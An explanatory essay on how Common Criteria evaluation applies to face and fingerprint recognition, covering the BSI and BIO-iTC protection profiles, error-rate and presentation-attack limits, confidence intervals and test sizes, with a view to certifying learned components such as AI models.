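# Common Criteria Certification of Face and Fingerprint Recognition, and What It Offers for Certifying AI Models

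## How Common Criteria evaluation works and what a biometric system does

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, or Common Criteria (CC), is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. Developers use it to state what security an IT product provides, and independent laboratories use it to check those claims. Laboratories commonly evaluate operating systems, databases and smart cards. They have also evaluated some face and fingerprint recognition products, and detectors that reject photographs, masks and artificial fingers. These products are unusual because developers now mostly train the central parts on data instead of writing the decision rule by hand. AI models are also trained on data, so biometric certification is a natural place to look for a precedent for certifying them. Whether the precedent is a good one depends on the details of the method.

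*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard to 1994, when the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged the older American, Canadian and European criteria. One aim was to spare vendors repeated evaluations of similar products. The last major revision came out in November 2022. A newer edition of the first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), mainly updates terminology and corrects mistakes. A companion document, the Common Methodology (CEM, or ISO/IEC 18045), describes the evaluator's work.

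### From security target to certificate

A phone maker that wants a certificate for face unlock must first specify the target of evaluation (TOE), the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory will examine. Common Criteria (2022) allows the TOE to be a whole product, part of one, or several products together, provided that nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

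The maker then writes the security target (ST), which states the security claims for this one product. It lists what needs protecting, the threats to it and any assumptions about the product's environment. It also divides the countermeasures into those the TOE must provide and those its environment must provide. This division matters to anyone who relies on a certificate, because the laboratory checks only the TOE's countermeasures and assumes that the environment is as the ST describes it.

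The maker can start from a protection profile (PP), a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product, such as mobile devices. A PP-Module adds requirements for a particular feature. The Biometrics Security international Technical Community (BIO-iTC), whose members work in industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities, writes the module for biometric unlocking. According to Common Criteria's *Biometrics Security* page, the group published version 2.0 in March 2025. BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), released in January 2026, is a draft of the next version. The module builds on a protection profile for mobile devices, which covers the rest of the phone, including the PIN and the isolated processing area where biometric data has to stay.

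The core of a security target is two kinds of requirement. A security functional requirement (SFR) specifies what the product must do. For example, under one SFR in the biometric module, the phone may enrol a face or finger only after the user has authenticated by other means, such as a PIN. A security assurance requirement (SAR) specifies what evidence the developer must supply and what the evaluator must do with it. The evaluator may have to read design documents, test the product or examine the physical security of the site where the developer builds it.

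Seven ready-made packages of SARs, the evaluation assurance levels EAL1 to EAL7, make it unnecessary to assemble a set from scratch. The level measures how thorough the evaluation was. Sun and colleagues warn against reading it as a security score, because the security target of a product at a higher level may list fewer security functions than that of a rival at a lower level. Comparing two products by level is fair only if their security targets list the same features.

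AVA_VAN is the family of SARs that matters most for attacks on biometrics. It covers vulnerability analysis, in which the evaluator looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The EU regulation on EUR-Lex (2025) defines an AVA_VAN level by how much work the evaluator does to determine how well the product resists exploitation. Each of the five levels corresponds to an attacker with a certain attack potential, which measures the expertise, time and resources an attack takes. At level 5, the product has to withstand the most capable attacker.

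Once the security target is written, a licensed laboratory checks whether its requirements, if met, would counter the threats, and whether the document as a whole is consistent. The laboratory then applies the SARs to the product one by one and writes up its findings in a technical report that ends in a pass or a fail. A pass means that the evaluation met all the SARs. This gives the specified level of assurance, or grounds for confidence, that the TOE meets its SFRs, but it does not establish that the product is secure in general.

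A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. This has traditionally been a government body, and in many countries it still is. In the EU, national bodies could issue no new certificates after 27 February 2026, according to *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), guidance from the Swedish certification body CSEC. Private bodies now certify under the EUCC, the EU's own version of the scheme. The *EUCC* page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which the scheme ties to AVA_VAN. One private certifier, described in atsec's *One year of EUCC*, is authorised up to AVA_VAN level 4.

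Other countries recognise the result through a treaty-like agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). The Common Criteria portal lists 18 members that authorise certificates and 18 that only accept them. According to CSEC, a certificate from a private EU certifier can carry the CCRA mark only if a government participant licenses the certifier and the laboratory and also reviews the certificate itself. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page says that recognition covers only certificates against collaborative protection profiles, which an international community writes, and certificates at EAL1 and EAL2. Both kinds can include optional requirements for fixing flaws. If one country certifies a product at EAL5 without such a profile, the others need only treat it as EAL2.

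Common Criteria allows wide freedom over what to evaluate and how, but warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant properties can produce meaningless results. It also states that an evaluation is meaningful only in relation to the properties and methods it used. The value of evaluating a face or fingerprint system therefore depends largely on which properties a laboratory can sensibly evaluate, and those depend on how the system reaches its decision.

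### What happens when a phone recognises its owner

The owner enrols before the first unlock. The phone captures samples of the face or finger, extracts features from them and stores the result as a template. At each later unlock, it captures a new sample, extracts its features and compares them with the template. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, reduce the process to a sensor, a feature extractor and a matcher; the BIO-iTC module divides it into more parts.

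A camera or fingerprint reader first captures a digital sample of the face or finger. A quality check then discards samples that are too poor to use, for example because the face was in the dark or the finger touched only the edge of the sensor. The module requires this check at enrolment and at every verification, but a developer can use its own quality measure and keep the details in a confidential document.

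Next the phone extracts features, reducing the sample to a compact digital description. This description has to meet two conflicting goals: it should differ clearly from other people's, yet change little between samples from the same person, even if that person has since grown a beard or is pressing harder on the sensor. Users don't type in a name when unlocking a phone, so it compares the new features with every stored template and computes a similarity score for each.

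The phone accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold and refuses otherwise. This check is a single line of ordinary code, `score >= threshold`, but the choice of threshold determines how often the phone accepts an impostor and how often it refuses the legitimate user.

A presentation attack means showing something to the sensor in order to interfere with the system. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) groups the common attacks against faces into photographs, videos and masks. Raising the recognition threshold is a poor defence, because the score measures resemblance and a faithful copy of the owner's face should score high. Presentation attack detection (PAD) therefore uses a separate detector to judge whether the sample comes from a live person who is present. It may look for signs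 of life such as blinking, or for traces of paper or a screen. This detector is optional in the module, and it makes its own errors, which testers measure with separate metrics.

### Four error rates and one threshold

Recognition can fail by accepting the wrong person or by refusing the right one. Testers count each kind of failure in two ways, which gives four rates:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of single comparisons in which the system wrongly matches a stranger's sample to someone else's template.
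- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of single comparisons in which it fails to match a sample to the same person's own template.
- The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of whole transactions in which it accepts a wrong person.
- The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of whole transactions in which it refuses the right person.

The strangers in these definitions present their own face or finger without trying to imitate the enrolled person's, which the standards call a zero-effort impostor attempt. A low FMR therefore doesn't show whether a system can resist fakes.

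The phone accepts any score at or above the threshold. Suppose ten samples from owners, each compared with that owner's own template, score 48, 57, 63, 71, 74, 78, 82, 85, 90 and 94 out of 100. Ten samples from strangers score 5, 11, 14, 19, 23, 28, 34, 41, 52 and 66.

| Threshold | Strangers matched | FMR | Owners not matched | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
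| 60 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 70 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 80 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 6 of 10 | 60% |

No threshold removes both errors, because the two groups of scores overlap between 48 and 66. Raising the threshold from 40 to 70 keeps out all the strangers but also locks out three in ten owners. Raising it to 80 doubles the refusals with no visible gain, although ten strangers are far too few to show that the true FMR at 70 is zero. One rate alone is of little use for judging a product, since any developer can reach an excellent FMR by refusing nearly everybody. The module therefore requires a claim for both rates and sets a maximum for each. To lower both at once, a developer has to separate the two groups of scores further, usually with better samples or better features.

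The rates per comparison (FMR and FNMR) can differ a good deal from the rates per transaction (FAR and FRR). If a phone with an FMR of 1 in 20,000 stores two templates and permits five tries, a stranger gets up to ten comparisons, and the FAR can be as high as 1 in 2,000. It will probably be somewhat lower, because the comparisons are not independent: a stranger who looks nothing like the owner on the first try still won't on the fifth. Retries also help the owner less than they would if each try were independent. With an FNMR of 5%, three independent failures in a row would occur about once in 8,000 transactions, but a finger that is wet on the first try tends to be wet on the third as well. The quality check can also raise the FRR without changing the FNMR, since an owner whose samples it keeps discarding may never reach the comparison.

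### Which parts come from training

A learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Most of the system just described can be ordinary software, and the threshold is a number the developer picks after looking at scores. Learned components are used mainly for feature extraction and attack detection.

Fingerprint matching is the classic example of hand-engineered recognition. Its features are minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. A conventional matcher records the position and direction of each point, aligns two prints as well as it can and counts how many points match. An engineer can write down every step, including how far apart two points can be and still match.

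Face recognition now works differently. A neural network turns the image into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and a common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, *u* and *v*:

*s*(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The formula is simple and contains almost nothing specific to faces. Two pictures of one person land close together because of training, in which the developer adjusts the network's weights over a very large set of labelled images. Jain and colleagues give about 8 million face images as the usual scale for the research systems they survey. They contrast handcrafted features, such as fingerprint minutiae, with learned features, such as deep face representations. Some fingerprint systems were already using learned features in 2021. Jain and colleagues cite a fingerprint matcher that its developers trained on 445,000 prints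 from 38,291 fingers, and they describe systems that combine handcrafted and learned features.

Attack detectors are now also mostly learned from data. A developer collects recordings of genuine users and of fakes and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Some hand-designed checks are still used, such as asking the user to respond to a challenge. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues write that public collections of genuine and fake samples prompted many of the new methods, and that each new kind of attack calls for new countermeasures.

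### What an evaluator can check

In a Common Criteria evaluation of a conventional product, the evaluator can follow a chain of documents. The SFR specifies what the product must do, the design describes how it does it, and the implementation representation, usually source code, is the lowest layer. From EAL4 upwards, the evaluator can see this layer and compare it with the design. If the design of a minutiae matcher allows two points to pair only within a certain distance, the evaluator can find the line of code that applies the limit and demonstrate a fault if the number is wrong.

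The evaluator cannot complete this chain for a learned component. For a face network, the evaluator can still confirm that the code loads the right file of weights, multiplies the numbers correctly and compares the score with the right threshold. But the rule that separates one face from another is in the weights, and no design document states what any weight should be. The developer never had such a specification, only training images and a measure of success. Access to the weights, or even the training data, would give the evaluator more to read but no specification to check it against. Jain and colleagues list the "seemingly black-box decisions" of most recognition systems among the open problems of trust in biometrics.

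The biometric module avoids the difficulty because its requirement for verification concerns only error rates, so a minutiae matcher and a neural network undergo the same test. The module's diagram of the subsystems comes with a note that the developer may design the product differently. Neither the description of the design nor the requirement for verification mentions machine learning, and the same is true of the earlier version, BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022).

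Even before neural networks, evaluators had to measure how often a minutiae matcher confused two people. They could not work out its error rates from the source code, however complete the specification, because those rates depend on the users' fingers and the state of the sensor.

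## How the requirement for a learned component is written

A laboratory cannot pass or fail a product on an aim such as "reject fake fingers". Somebody must first decide which fakes count, how many may get through and how much testing is enough. For recognition, biometric requirements are statistical and fairly complete. The requirements for attack detection are looser, and Germany's IT security authority has declined to set any numerical limit for it.

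### Fake fingers in the German profiles

That authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), commissioned two protection profiles in 2009, BSI-CC-PP-0062 and BSI-CC-PP-0063, for fingerprint spoof detection, an older name for PAD. The first, BSI's *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile based on Organisational Security Policies* (2009), covers only the spoof detector. The recognition system behind the detector is part of the environment, so that system's error rates are out of scope.

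The Common Criteria include a catalogue of SFRs. In 2009 it had nothing on biometrics, so the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, which wrote the profile, defined an extended component (a requirement from outside the catalogue). Under this component, FPT_SPOD.1, the product "shall be able to detect whether a presented fingerprint is spoofed or genuine". The product must give a yes or no answer, not just a confidence value for another system to interpret. The developer fills in what the product does after each answer and what other information it passes on. If that information includes a score, users must not see it, since an attacker could use it to improve a fake.

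This requirement contains no number, so a strict reading would fail any detector that ever missed a fake, while a loose one would pass a detector that had caught a single fake. The profile makes the requirement testable with a list of fakes. A separate policy calls for adequate detection of every artificial finger in a standard toolbox, and "spoofed" covers only fakes already known to defeat fingerprint systems. The profile doesn't specify how many misses are still "adequate". It also requires evaluators to use a separate guidance document.

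There are two profiles because a profile can justify its requirements in two ways. It can start from threats, which describe what an attacker might do, or from organisational security policies, which are rules the product must follow in any case. Profile 0062 contains only policies. It has the assurance requirements of EAL2 except AVA_VAN.2, the vulnerability analysis, so the evaluator does not have to look for fakes that are missing from the toolbox. The certification report, BSI (2010), lists only one other difference from EAL2, an added requirement for handling flaws.

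BSI deliberately left the vulnerability analysis out of profile 0062. It intended the profile for uses where it is enough to know that the detector works as claimed, and it states that such an evaluation ignores attackers who try different or innovative fakes. A certificate under this profile is therefore decent evidence of how the detector handles a fixed set of fakes, but very little evidence of how it handles others. BSI dropped the threats from the profile to make this limitation plain, and it generally recommends the threat-based counterpart, profile 0063, instead. It also expected flaws in spoof detectors to be found later, so it added the requirement for handling them.

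### A modular profile with blanks for the numbers

BSI's *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile* (2021), numbered BSI-CC-PP-0118, covers other biometrics as well as fingerprints. Its base part covers settings, audit records and the deletion of leftover data. The developer adds packages to this base in one of four main combinations: attack detection alone, recognition alone, both together, or both with protection of the enrolment process. A package for administrators' logins can be added to any of these. If the product recognises people but has no attack detection, its security target must state the assumption that presentation attacks are detected or prevented by other means in the product's surroundings, such as a guard standing next to the reader.

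BSI took the extended components for this profile from the international standard ISO/IEC 19989-1, *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020). The standard supplements the Common Criteria with functional components for biometrics and with extra evaluation activities, for both recognition performance and attack detection. It is now due for revision. ISO/IEC 19792, published in a new edition in 2025, sets out more general principles for evaluating the security of biometric systems, so a developer who needs wording for a security target would use 19989-1.

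The basic component of FIA_BVR, the standard's family of components for recognition, is a template that developers fill in. They name the body characteristic, choose FMR or FAR and set a maximum for it, then do the same for FNMR or FRR. BSI sets the objective that the error rates meet national or international criteria but doesn't prescribe the maxima, so a buyer has to look them up in each security target before comparing two certified products.

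Another component limits the failure-to-enrol rate, the share of people the system cannot enrol. Without this limit, a developer could get a very low FNMR by turning away everyone with worn fingerprints and measuring only the rest.

The standard's requirement for attack detection is FPT_PAD. BSI uses its wording, which requires the product to distinguish genuine presentations from attacks that use the artefacts the developer lists. The wording has no place to specify an error rate. BSI says it did not follow the full metric-based approach of ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD), because metrics do not suit this kind of security certification. It refers to that standard's introduction for the reasons.

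One argument for BSI's position is that attackers choose their method, so an average miss rate can understate how often they succeed. If a detector stops nine kinds of fake every time and a tenth kind half the time, its miss rate averaged over the ten kinds is 5%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth kind gets in on about half of their tries. By contrast, people who try their own finger on a phone they have found are roughly a random draw from the population, so a rate measured on a sample of strangers is a reasonable forecast of how often they will get in. An argument against BSI's position is that without a required rate, evaluators have no agreed point at which to fail a detector, and two laboratories may draw the line in different places.

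Like profile 0062, the 2021 profile leaves out AVA_VAN. This is harder to justify because the 2021 profile does list threats, including an attacker who uses an artefact. BSI deals with this by assuming that the attacker concentrates on obvious attacks that the evaluation also considers, so the evaluation covers the threat by definition. BSI also assumes that nobody can bypass the sensor by technical means.

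### The module for unlocking a phone

BIO-iTC filled in the blanks in its module for biometric unlocking. The group started drafting in October 2017 and released version 1.0 in May 2020. Version 1.1, released in September 2022, made corrections and addressed comments from NIAP, the US certification scheme. Version 2.0 (2025) updated the levels of attack detection and moved the module to the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria.

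Version 2.1 was a draft in January 2026 and has probably been published since. According to BIO-iTC's *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document v2.1 Overview* (2026), comments were open until 7 February, with a second draft to follow before publication. ICCC's *Biometric Security iTC Status Update*, the abstract for a conference talk on 30 September 2026, lists the publication of version 2.1 among the changes since 2025, but it was written before the talk and may describe a plan. The overview of the draft mentions a new table for rating attacks and new annexes for the higher detection levels, but no change to the error limits, so these are probably the same as in version 2.0.

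#### The limits for recognition

The requirement for recognition is called FIA_MBV_EXT.1. The developer first selects the characteristic (eye, face, fingerprint or vein) and then claims two error rates within these limits:

- The FMR or FAR may be at most 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.
- The FNMR or FRR may be at most 5%, or 1 in 20.
- Each limit applies to the upper bound of a confidence interval of at least 80%.

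This is the FIA_BVR template with the worst permissible values written in. A developer may claim better values, and the laboratory then evaluates the product against the claim.

A confidence interval is a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. Suppose testers see one false match in 10,000 independent comparisons. The observed rate is exactly 0.01%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The upper bound of the interval is above the limit, so the product fails. To pass, a developer needs an observed rate some way below the limit or a larger test. A confidence level of 80% is modest, and BIO-iTC itself points developers to the 95% level, which a standard on biometric testing recommends for tests in which no error occurs.

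BIO-iTC doesn't derive its limits, but it lists figures from elsewhere for developers to consider. The 2017 guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, require an FMR of 1 in 1,000 or lower, which is ten times as lenient as the module's limit. ISO/IEC 29156 suggests FARs of 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% for basic, medium and high assurance, so the module's limit matches the medium figure. Several phone makers specify a FAR below 0.002% for fingerprints, five times as strict as the module, but recommend an FRR below 10%, twice the rate the module permits. BIO-iTC asked for a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better "with adequate confidence level" when it commented on a draft of newer NIST guidelines in its *Comment Template for: NIST SP 800-63-4 Suite*.

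BIO-iTC reminds developers that the target rate directly affects how many test subjects they need and how long the test takes. Developers may also set different targets for different biometric characteristics, since not all characteristics can reach the same accuracy. The figure in a security target therefore depends partly on what the developer judges it can achieve and has the resources to demonstrate.

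Unlike the German profile, the module has no limit on failures to enrol. BIO-iTC does not consider them relevant to security when the purpose is to unlock a device. This is reasonable for preventing break-ins, because somebody whose finger the phone won't enrol can keep using the PIN, but the FNMR then covers only the people who managed to enrol.

#### Why attack detection is optional

BIO-iTC made attack detection optional in a draft of 5 December 2019. The revision history lists no reason for the change, which may have followed from version 2.0 of the group's Essential Security Requirements, a document that states its members' common needs. That version is dated 20 November 2019, two weeks before the draft, in a status sheet (Common Criteria, 2021).

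The module's scope suggests a more substantial reason. It covers only unlocking a device that someone has normally already unlocked with a PIN or password since it was switched on. BIO-iTC names verification accuracy as the main concern for this use and accepts that presentation attacks may be out of scope. The only attacker every product must resist is the zero-effort impostor.

The draft of version 2.1 adds a second threat, an attacker who makes an artefact from publicly available instructions, but only if the developer claims attack detection. In a Common Criteria document, the threats usually come first and determine what the product has to do, but here the developer's choice of features determines which threats apply. The document remains consistent because every listed threat has a countermeasure, but leaving out the second threat doesn't mean that owners of phones without a detector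 face fewer fakes.

BIO-iTC has at least made the developer's choice about attack detection explicit. In version 1.1, published as Common Criteria's *MOD BIO v1.1*, attack detection is an optional requirement, so the developer of a phone without it could leave the subject out. BIO-iTC's *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document v1.2 Overview* describes a later draft that added a requirement to link the evaluation more clearly to whether the product claims attack detection. In the 2.1 draft, such a requirement, FIA_PAD_EXT.1, makes the developer select PAD-L1, PAD-L2, PAD-L3 or "no PAD", once for enrolment and once for verification. The verification level can't be lower than the enrolment level. A phone with "no PAD" for both still conforms to the module.

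#### The limits for attack detection

If the developer claims attack detection, FIA_MBV_EXT.3 sets a maximum for the IAPAR, the share of attacks with one type of artefact that the system accepts. The maximum is 15% at PAD-L1 and 7% at PAD-L2 and PAD-L3, where the draft also calls for a deeper vulnerability analysis. BIO-iTC explains in its introduction to the PAD toolbox that the IAPAR measures the full system, not the matcher and the detector separately. A fake therefore counts as stopped if either the detector recognises it or the matcher rejects it as too unlike the owner.

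Counting each type of artefact separately partly answers the objection about averages. A fake that works half the time will fail the product even if nine others are harmless, provided that it is among the artefacts tested. But the 15% limit is generous, because a product can pass even if an attacker with the right artefact succeeds about once in seven tries.

The same printed limit can be much stricter for one product than for another, because what counts as a try varies. BIO-iTC has the evaluator calculate the IAPAR from single attempts if the developer has claimed the FMR and FNMR, and from whole transactions if the claim is for the FAR and FRR. Suppose a transaction allows five attempts and each has a 15% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed in 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, of transactions. As with other retries, the true figure would probably be lower.

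Unlike the requirement for recognition, this one also has no confidence interval and no matching limit on false alarms. Without a confidence interval, an observed IAPAR of exactly 15% passes, however few presentations were tested, unless the testing rules require more. The module doesn't use the BPCER, the share of genuine presentations that the detector mistakes for attacks. False alarms that cause the phone to refuse its owner count towards the FRR but, like samples that fail the quality check, may not affect the FNMR.

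BIO-iTC doesn't explain why it chose 15% and 7%. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, uses the same two figures. The revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) shows that it had adopted them by September 2021. The module's updated levels date from 2025, so BIO-iTC may have followed FIDO, but the shared figures alone don't establish that.

For enrolment, FIA_MBE_EXT.3 requires the product to prevent anyone from enrolling an artefact, and doesn't specify how often it may fail. No trained detector can prevent this every time, so the requirement has the same problem as the 2009 wording.

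#### Uses that the module excludes

BIO-iTC excludes payments, online banking and other sensitive services from the module. It describes them as a separate use that needs its own profile or module with a higher level of assurance. A phone may well use the same sensor and template to approve a payment, but a certificate based on this module gives no assurance for that use, even if the software is identical.

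The 2.1 draft moves a little closer to it. Its annexes for PAD-L2 and PAD-L3 do not define a use of their own, but BIO-iTC writes that they align with the sensitive services that the main text leaves out. They also cover only face and fingerprint. They set stricter requirements for attack detection but keep the FMR limit at 0.01%.

### The form of a statistical requirement

Taken together, these texts show what a requirement has to specify before a laboratory can test a learned component against it. It needs a function, a metric for errors in that function, a limit, a level of confidence and the conditions under which all this applies. If testers count *k* errors in *n* trials under the stated conditions, the product passes when

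*U*(*k*, *n*) ≤ *L*

where *L* is the limit and *U* is the upper bound of the confidence interval at the chosen level. Only the recognition requirement in the BIO-iTC module has all five elements.

| Requirement | Function | Metric | Limit | Confidence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPT_SPOD.1, BSI, 2009 | Tell fake fingers from real ones | None | None | None | Fakes in the toolbox; stated environmental range |
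| FIA_BVR-EXT.1, BSI, 2021 | Verify a user | FMR or FAR; FNMR or FRR | Developer's choice | None | Suitable surroundings; no bypass of the sensor |
| FPT_PAD-EXT.1, BSI, 2021 | Tell attacks from genuine presentations | None | None | None | Artefacts that the developer lists |
| FIA_MBV_EXT.1, BIO-iTC, 2026 draft | Verify a user | FMR or FAR; FNMR or FRR | 0.01%; 5% | At least 80% | Strangers who make no effort to imitate; unlocking only |
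| FIA_MBV_EXT.3, BIO-iTC, 2026 draft | Reject artefacts | IAPAR | 15% or 7% | None | Artefacts made to BIO-iTC's instructions; unlocking only |

The conditions at the end of the requirement affect how much protection an error rate provides. A rate of 1 in 10,000 protects a phone only if a thief can't make 10,000 tries. The module leaves that to the mobile device profile, which covers the limits on failed attempts and the delays after them. Lighting and other surroundings can also change the result, and both German profiles require the developer to identify the environmental factors that matter and the acceptable range for each. A product that meets its limits in an office has not been shown to meet them on a dark street unless the stated range includes such conditions.

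A statistical requirement also changes what counts as a violation. The same module has an ordinary requirement that the phone not send unencrypted biometric data outside its security boundary, and a single leaked fingerprint image would prove that the product breaks it. But if a stranger's face unlocks the phone, the product may still meet its error-rate requirement, because one false match is compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Even several false matches wouldn't be enough for the owner to refute the claimed rate. That would take another test of similar size under the same conditions.

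The limit also applies to the overall rate across all users. A system with an FNMR of 2% for nine-tenths of its users and 20% for the remaining tenth has an overall rate of 3.8%, below the 5% maximum. It would pass if the test were large enough, and the requirement as worded would not reveal the difference between the two groups.

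## How recognition error rates are claimed and checked

A developer who claims that a phone accepts at most one stranger in 10,000 has to run a test large enough to bring the upper bound *U*(*k*, *n*) down to 0.01%. Testing 10,000 strangers is not enough, even if the phone rejects them all, because a phone with a true false-accept rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing that result.

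### How many trials the claim needs

Suppose a system's true error rate is *p* and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no error at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they see none, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Setting 3/*n* equal to 0.0001 gives *n* = 30,000, so the developer needs 30,000 impostor trials without an error.

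This is a problem even for good products. A phone with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, would still make at least one error in about a quarter of such tests. Developers therefore aim for error rates well below any limit, as the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) points out.

The biometric module lets developers claim less than 95% confidence. At 80%, the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.2, the bound falls to 1.61/*n*, and about 16,100 error-free trials are enough. A developer can also run all 30,000 trials and still pass with one false accept. With either option, a phone exactly at the limit passes about one time in five instead of one time in twenty.

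These figures treat the 80% confidence level as one-sided, with the remaining 20% entirely above the bound. In a two-sided interval, only 10% lies above the upper end, so the developer needs about 23,000 error-free trials. BIO-iTC's wording allows either interpretation.

### From 174 people to 30,102 trials

Hardly any developer could recruit 30,000 strangers, so testers record a template and samples from each person in a much smaller group, and a computer compares each person's samples with everyone else's templates. *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (Common Criteria, 2022), BIO-iTC's instructions for evaluators for version 1.1 of the module, includes a worked example of this cross-comparison.

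In the example, a phone disables fingerprint unlocking after five failed attempts, so a transaction consists of up to five attempts, and each person may contribute only one. With 174 people, each compared with the other 173, the developer gets 174 × 173 = 30,102 impostor transactions. If none of them succeeds, the developer can claim a FAR of 0.01% with 95% confidence.

The same people supply only 174 genuine transactions. With an FRR limit of 5% and a confidence of 80%, BIO-iTC finds that five owners may be refused. That gives an observed FRR of 2.9%, with an upper bound of 4.5%.

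The count of 30,102 includes every pair of people twice, once with the first person's sample against the second's template and once the other way round. BIO-iTC doesn't allow this double count if the matching algorithm is symmetric. The cosine score used in face recognition is symmetric, so a developer who relies on it would probably have to count each pair once and recruit more people:

| Confidence that the rate is below 0.01% | Error-free trials needed | People, counting both orders | People, counting each pair once |
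|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30,000 | 174 | 246 |
| 90% (upper end of a two-sided 80% interval) | 23,000 | 153 | 216 |
| 80% (one-sided) | 16,100 | 128 | 180 |

A developer who claims the FMR instead of the FAR needs far fewer people, because the five samples from each person count separately. In this example, 78 people are enough (78 × 77 × 5 = 30,030), and up to 14 of the 390 genuine attempts may fail, provided that each failure comes from a different person.

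### Comparisons that share a person

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but these comparisons are not independent because each of the 174 people takes part in 346 of the 30,102 comparisons. One person whose fingerprint is easily matched by strangers' can cause several errors, and if the group happens to include nobody like that, the test may show no errors.

Whenever errors cluster on certain people, a clean test is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests, and the difference can be large. Suppose that one person in 200 has a template that 2% of strangers match, and that strangers never match the other templates. The true error rate is 2% of 1/200, or 1 in 10,000. Under the rule of three, a product with this rate should have a 5% chance of a clean test. With 174 people, the chance is about 43%, mainly because many groups of that size include nobody with such a template.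 These numbers are invented, and real errors may be less concentrated.

BIO-iTC permits full cross-comparison because it is "commonly agreed" that the statistical loss is acceptable, but BIO-iTC doesn't say how large the loss is. It rules out comparing two body parts of the same person, such as the left and right iris.

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric performance testing, includes the bootstrap, a method that accounts for the same people appearing in many comparisons. Version 3.0 of FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, an older version, describes the steps. The laboratory draws 245 people at random with replacement from a group of 245, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each person drawn, it draws other people's templates and that person's recorded transactions in the same way. It then calculates a FAR. It repeats the whole process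 at least 1,000 times and takes as the upper bound the value that 80% of the results stay below. If one person caused most of the errors, some of the redrawn groups will omit that person and others will include them two or three times, so the results spread out and the bound rises.

The bootstrap does not help when a test has no errors, because every redrawn group has none either. FIDO then uses the rule of three, but it counts more cautiously than BIO-iTC. With five transactions each, its 245 people produce 298,900 comparisons, but FIDO counts only the 29,890 different pairs of people for the rule of three. On that count, BIO-iTC's 78 people make 3,003 pairs, which support an error rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, ten times the module's limit.

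Counting each pair only once doesn't make the pairs independent, because each person still appears in 244 of them. In the invented example, a group of 245 would have about a 30% chance of a test with no errors. To rule out that kind of clustering, a developer has to recruit more people rather than collect extra samples from the same ones.

BIO-iTC acknowledges that the literature has found several problems with how ISO/IEC 19795-1 calculates confidence intervals, and it lets developers use an alternative, such as the Agresti–Coull interval, if they describe it and justify the choice. The textbook interval extends a multiple of the standard error either side of the observed error rate. This works poorly when errors are rare, and if there are no errors in the test, the interval has zero width. The Agresti–Coull method first adds a few imaginary trials, half of them errors, which pulls the estimate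 away from zero.

The choice of method can decide whether a product passes. BIO-iTC gives an example with five refusals among 174 owners and a bound of 4.5%. This matches the textbook method with 1.28 standard errors, the multiple for a two-sided 80% interval. The Agresti–Coull method gives a bound of 5.05% at the same confidence, and only four refusals would be acceptable.

ISO/IEC 19795-1 gives formulas for intervals for the FMR and FNMR, but covers the FAR and FRR only indirectly, for single-attempt transactions. BIO-iTC lets the developer apply the same formulas to longer transactions by treating each transaction as one attempt.

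### What the evaluator checks

The developer does all this work. For the recognition requirement, BIO-iTC instructs the evaluator to rely solely on the developer's performance report. The evaluator checks that the report has the required contents, that the developer tested in an objective and repeatable way, and that the upper bounds do not exceed the rates in the security target. If these checks succeed, the product passes without the evaluator measuring an error rate.

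The evaluator tests the phone directly for related requirements, for example by trying to enrol a finger without first entering the PIN, or by presenting poor samples to confirm that the quality check rejects them. BIO-iTC exempts the error rates from this testing because the module covers only low-stakes unlocking and the phone limits consecutive failed attempts. It concludes that the evaluator doesn't need to gather large numbers of test subjects.

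This argument fairly shows that a wrong figure would do limited harm. If a phone's true FAR were ten times the claimed 1 in 10,000, a thief with one stolen phone would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in on each try, and the phone would demand the PIN after a limited number of tries. However, the argument gives no reason to think that the claimed figure is right.

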